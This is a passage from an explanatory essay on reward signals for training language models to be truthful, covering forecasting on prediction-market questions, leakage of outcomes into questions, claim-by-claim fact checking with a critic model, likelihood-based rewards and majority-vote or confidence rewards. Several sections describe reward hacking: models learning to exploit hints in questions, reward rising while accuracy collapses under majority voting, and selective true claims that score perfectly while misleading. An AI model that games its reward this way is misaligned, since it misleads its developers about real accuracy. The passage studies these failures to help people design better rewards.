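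The developer doesn't have to wait two years, because a model can be trained to predict events that have already happened, provided they happened after its training text ends. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents implies a 30% chance. One question was whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on 19 February. For each question, the researchers picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date.

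Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model's two forecasts are 95% and 100%. The 100% forecast does slightly better nine times in ten and much worse the other time, so 95% has the lower average penalty. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes each small win count as much as the large loss. Training then pushes the model towards 100%. In one run, 39.3% of the forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share fell to 7.9%, although that model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

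The researchers trained the best version with a related algorithm, ReMax, on 10,000 Polymarket questions and another 100,000 written by a language model. They combined seven of its forecasts for each of 1,265 test questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
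| The trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket's price at the time | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. In a simulation with a one-share bet on every question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still profit from the market's mistakes.

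### When the outcome leaks into the question

A model that has seen the outcome can get the full reward without forecasting anything. News articles can reveal the outcome because editors update them after publication and search engines sometimes give the wrong date. Chandak and colleagues therefore avoided live search. They used a fixed monthly archive of news and gave their model only articles from at least a month before the question's resolution date.

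The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher in March collects questions that are already settled, including one about whether a minister will resign before December. That question can be settled by March only if she has resigned, so the answer to every such question is yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore restricted their test to questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

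Questions that hint at their own answers can also cause problems. When Chandak and colleagues left such questions in, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for the hints. Turtel and colleagues showed each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions lets the model memorise what happened.

*FutureWorld* (2026) removes most of these risks by training on questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, but the reward can't be given until those outcomes are known.

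### The noise of single events

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. Suppose the chance of a depression really was 30%, and one forecaster said 30% while another said 60%. If the depression comes, the second forecaster gets the lower penalty, 0.16 against 0.49, so the worse forecast scores better 30% of the time. Over ten independent questions like this one, the worse forecaster still scores better about 15% of the time, and over a hundred this almost never happens. Training can average out this noise if it has thousands of questions, but nobody can use the method to judge one forecast about one bank.

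Yes-or-no questions are especially noisy because a model can easily guess right despite bad reasoning. Chandak and colleagues prefer questions that ask for a name, which a model seldom gets right by luck. They reward both the right name and well-judged confidence. Rewarding only the name hurt calibration, while using only the Brier score discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models at forecasting events from May to August 2025. An earlier version of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* also reports fewer hallucinations on SimpleQA, which suggests that training a model to forecast can make it more careful about facts.

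Another way to reduce the noise is to replace the outcome with the market's price. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats the price as the best available estimate of the true probability. If the price is 30 cents, the forecaster who said 30% gets the better score every time. But the price reflects what traders believe, so if they all overlook the same risk, training teaches the model to overlook it too.

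### Models that do their own research

The models trained by Turtel and colleagues read headlines that somebody else had collected, while Mantic, a British forecasting company, gave its model more background. Its *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) describes training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, each with a research summary. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. It gained only 3 points when it had neither the summaries nor Mantic's forecasting tools. However, the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, so the model may have learned in training about events that followed the test questions.

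In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) included web search in the training. Their model could search up to three times per question, open pages and look up financial data, while filters removed anything published after the forecasting date. They trained it on 2,113 Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 later ones, without showing it the market's price.

The trained model scored 0.254, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 at about twenty times the cost. A difference of 0.002 on 265 questions is too small to establish which model is better, though Afifi and colleagues present it as a win over every leading model they tested. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than any of the models, and the market's price scored 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out those on which the market was already nearly certain.

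Training did reduce calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raise the share of questions for which the model submitted a forecast from 79% to nearly 100%. The model also searched less, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8.

In one of their examples, a forecast scored well despite poor reasoning. A version of the trained model had to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. The filters blocked the pages it tried to open, and the information it did find was old. In its notes, it listed as an uncertainty whether Trump would change his approach if he won the 2024 election. It gave a probability of 20%, the question resolved as "no", and the penalty was only 0.04. The reward scored only the probability, so it did not penalize the model's mistaken belief that the 2024 election was still to come.

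### AI and human forecasters in 2026

The best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs a forecasting site, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, on the institute's own test. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup on 5 September.

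These systems are usually more elaborate than the models Afifi and colleagues tested. Some combine models from several companies, and some use data behind paywalls.

The evidence for parity has weaknesses. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this and that many of the confidence intervals overlap. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but its objections are reasonable. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, so one may pass the human score by chance. On questions from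 prediction markets, superforecasters had earlier led by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares the tournament successes to exhibition matches. But he has changed his mind since 2025, when he thought language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

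### Laboratory experiments

An experiment also provides a truth signal. If a model proposes that a compound kills a certain bacterium, the bacteria in the dish will die or survive regardless of what the literature predicts. But experiments are slow and expensive. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in 10,400 steps, and waiting one day per step for laboratory results would have made the training take 28 years. Testing the model's 5.3 million training answers at €10 per experiment would have cost €53 million. Experiments are therefore better for checking a few promising claims than for supplying a reward for every answer.

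### Checking a text claim by claim

The chatbot's answer about the bank will also include claims about the past, such as the date and amount of the rescue. A developer can split a long answer into single claims and check each one against a source. FactScore, a common tool for this, measures the share of claims that the source supports. This method is thorough but takes a lot of work, because a short biography may contain thirty claims and training may involve many thousands of biographies.

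Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, reduce the number of checks by training a second model as a critic.

1. The first model writes a biography.
2. The critic picks out one claim that is probably false.
3. FactScore checks that claim against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0. Otherwise, the writer earns 1 and the critic 0.

A perfect critic would always find the most doubtful claim in a text. If that claim were true, the text would have no errors, so no other checks would be needed. A real critic misses some errors, but it improves along with the writer. The next table gives results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, with the average number of true and false claims per biography.

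| Training | True claims | False claims | Share true | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | None |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Reward model, no checks | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | None |
| Critic picks the claims to check | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic's method removed about three quarters of the false claims with less than a fifth of the exhaustive method's checks, but its biographies contained slightly fewer true claims. The test covered only 50 people, and FactScore supplied both the reward and the final score, so the table can't show errors that FactScore makes consistently. The reward measures whether claims match Wikipedia. If Wikipedia repeats the clerk's mistake about the poet's birthday, the critic earns a point for flagging the correct date as an error.

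The same method works for programs, where the critic proposes an input that might make the program fail. Nobody can list every possible input, so choosing good tests matters even more there.

### True parts, misleading whole

Suppose the chatbot answers the question about the bank with four true claims: "The government put €40 billion into the bank on 13 October. Output stopped falling the following June. Unemployment never rose above 9%. The finance minister received an award for her handling of the crisis." A reader will probably conclude that the rescue worked.

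Suppose that the central bank cut interest rates to zero in the same month, and that a neighbouring country let a similar bank fail and recovered just as quickly. The answer mentions neither fact, but it scores 100% when a program checks it claim by claim. A fuller answer with both facts and one wrong figure among ten claims would score 90%, so training on this score would favour the misleading answer.

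A developer could add a rubric, which is a list of facts that a fair answer must include. But people who disagree about the rescue will also disagree about which facts belong on the list. The developer could also have a model write out what the text implies and check that too. Here the text implies that the rescue prevented a depression, which is the claim nobody could check in the first place.

### Rewarding reasoning that makes a stored answer likely

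Sometimes a developer has a good reference answer but no program that can compare the model's answer with it, for instance when the reference is a paragraph that could be worded many ways. One solution is to skip the model's answer and measure how well its reasoning leads to the reference answer.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called VeriFree. The model writes its reasoning, then a program inserts the stored answer. The reward is the probability the model gives that answer after its reasoning. For example, if the stored answer is "55 years" and the model gives it a probability of 0.6 after one line of reasoning and 0.1 after another, those are the two rewards.

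When only one wording counts as correct, VeriFree's reward is the same on average as the reward from an ordinary check. With an ordinary check, after the first line of reasoning, the model would write "55 years" 60% of the time and get a reward of 1, and get 0 otherwise, so its average reward would also be 0.6. VeriFree gives that average directly, which removes the randomness of sampling an answer.

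Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 web questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens. They then tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in fourteen categories.

| Model size | Before training | VeriFree | Trained with a model as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3% | 46.9% | 47.0% |
| 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.5% | 63.0% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 67.2% | 65.9% |

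VeriFree did about as well as a separate verifier and needed less computing power. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 75.0% to 85.3% in mathematics and from 31.4% to 37.3% in law, so the gains weren't limited to subjects where a simple program can check answers.

The method breaks down for long answers. If a stored answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of 0.7²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³¹. Better reasoning might raise each token's probability to 0.75, but the whole answer's probability would still be practically zero. The difference is clear in the logarithm, which rises from about −71 to −58. Another method, NOVER, takes a kind of average over the tokens so that length matters less.

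Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several of these rewards on Qwen and Llama models. Only the rewards based on logarithms worked for both short and long answers. For short mathematical answers, they matched or slightly outperformed ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. For long answers, they only matched ordinary training on the stored answers without reasoning. When trained with these rewards on long answers, the models also shortened their reasoning to almost nothing, and attempts to keep it long made the results worse. So the method hasn't yet shown that reasoning improves answers that no program can check.

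Zhou and colleagues also object to how others have used the logarithm. Suppose the reasoning ends with seven apples but the stored answer is six. Training with the logarithm still makes "six" more likely after that reasoning, which teaches the model to write conclusions that don't follow. VeriFree largely avoids this because it gives little weight to a stored answer that is improbable after the reasoning.

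All of these rewards rely on whoever wrote the stored answer for truth. If the stored answer about the bank is an essay that credits the rescue, the model gets a higher reward for reasoning that leads to that conclusion, and the same program would reward the opposite reasoning if the essay took the opposite view. The logarithm of the stored answer's probability is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so the two-worlds argument applies to it too. These rewards also add a risk, because the model practises arguing for a conclusion that somebody else has fixed in advance.

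### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

In 2025, Zuo and colleagues also tried to do without stored answers, using a majority-vote training method they called TTRL. The model answers a question many times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that matches it. This can work because correct attempts agree, while mistakes are often scattered. Taking the most common answer had raised R1-Zero's competition score, and majority-vote training tries to make a model do that well in a single attempt.

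The method fails when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose 45% of a model's answers to a question share one wrong result, 40% are right, and the other 15% are scattered. The program treats the wrong result as correct and gives the right answers no reward. In the ideal solution to the training objective, the wrong answer's odds then grow by a factor of e^(1/τ).

| | Shared wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
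|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| After training, τ = 1 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| After training, τ = 0.25 | 98% | 2% | Under 1% |

The reward rises from 45% to 98% while accuracy falls from 40% to 2%, so a developer who watches only the reward will think that training is going well. If the right answer had started at 45% and the wrong one at 40%, the same procedure would have raised accuracy to 98%. Chance also matters when the number of attempts is limited. In 64 attempts, the shared wrong answer appears more often than the right one only about 64% of the time, and less often about 31% of the time.

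A model's confidence can replace the vote as the reward. Intuitor, a method that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, rewards a model for "self-certainty", which is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens and low when it spreads the probability evenly. Self-certainty can be measured from a single attempt. But a model can also increase it by writing more predictable text, whether or not the text is true.

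Rahman and colleagues tested both rewards on Qwen and Llama models. Majority voting gave lasting improvements only to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics-specialised model. A general Qwen model improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps, when it began to give the same output every time, making its votes unanimous. Training with the confidence reward collapsed in every setting. These results help explain why majority-vote labels worked nearly as well as correct ones for Shao and colleagues, who used a mathematics-specialised Qwen model and took the votes from the original model instead of updating them during training.

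The mathematical text and worked-out reasoning that had helped a Llama base model cope with wrong labels also helped it learn from majority votes.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) looks for agreement across questions. A search program labels a set of claims as true or false and keeps changing the labels until the model can predict each label well from the others, with few contradictions. On school mathematics and TruthfulQA, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones. The method can only find distinctions the model already makes, so it failed when the researchers wanted the labels to follow an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun.

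Such agreement is useful evidence when a model has learned more than its usual answers show, but it can't correct errors the model has learned. If the model learned "3 May" from the biographies, its answers will agree on that date even if the poet was born on 2 May. A set of related misconceptions can also be mutually predictable, like the consistent false rules in Krestnikov's training texts. All these rewards fail the truth-signal test because a program calculates them from the model's own output.

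### Claims that have no check so far

The claim that the rescue prevented a depression is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can test many counterfactuals with a randomized experiment. They can't observe how a patient who took a drug would have done without it, but they can give the drug to a random half of a large group and compare the average outcomes of the two halves. They can't test the bank rescue this way because there is no large group of nearly identical countries to divide at random.

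Forecasting is a limited check on claims about whether a bank rescue prevents a depression. A forecaster can estimate the chance of a depression with a rescue and without one, but the government will either rescue the bank or not, so only one of the two forecasts can be scored. Scoring many such forecasts wouldn't settle the matter either, because governments tend to step in when things are worst, so the crises with rescues aren't directly comparable to those without.

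| | With a rescue | Without a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Severe crises | 12 depressions in 40 (30%) | 5 in 10 (50%) |
| Mild crises | 0 in 10 (0%) | 2 in 40 (5%) |
| All crises | 12 in 50 (24%) | 7 in 50 (14%) |

In this example, rescues make a depression less likely in both kinds of crisis, yet depressions follow rescues more often. A forecaster who knows only whether there was a rescue would get the best score by predicting a 24% chance of depression with a rescue and 14% without one, which suggests that rescues do harm. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts still place AI systems below top superforecasters.

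Most people would say there is a hidden fact about what would have happened to the country without the rescue, though some philosophers doubt that there always is one. If the economy depends partly on chance, we may only be able to say that a depression would have had, for example, a 40% probability. Either way, economists can gather evidence about the claim by comparing similar countries and testing their theories on other predictions, but there is no test of it that a program could run to assign a reward.

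Some contested interpretations concern a hidden fact, but others may not. Suppose that during a bank rescue, the finance minister promised that state ownership would be "temporary", and historians disagree about whether she meant months or years. She presumably had something in mind, and a diary might reveal it. Historians might also disagree about whether the rescue "marked the end of the free market" in that country. They may know all the same events and differ only over which ones matter most. It is disputed whether any further fact would make one of them right.

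People also ask whether the government was right to spend public money on the bank. Parts of an answer can be checked, such as what the rescue cost and who benefited, but the judgement itself depends on how much weight to give savers, taxpayers and fairness. Some philosophers, called moral realists, think some such judgements are true regardless of what anyone thinks, while others deny this. A developer can train a model on ratings of these answers without settling that dispute. The training teaches the model what the raters value, but a high rating doesn't show whether those values are correct.

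Advice often goes unchecked for the more ordinary reason that the developer never learns how it turned out. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot during the crisis whether to move her savings to another bank, follows its advice and never mentions it again. Whether she lost money is a plain fact, but the developer doesn't find out. A follow-up message a year later could help, although many users wouldn't reply and some wouldn't want the company to ask. In this case, her bank records and the interest rates and losses published by both banks would even show how she would have done with the other choice. If she had instead asked whether to leave her husband, and had left, the developer could learn how she felt a year later, but not how she would have felt if she had stayed.
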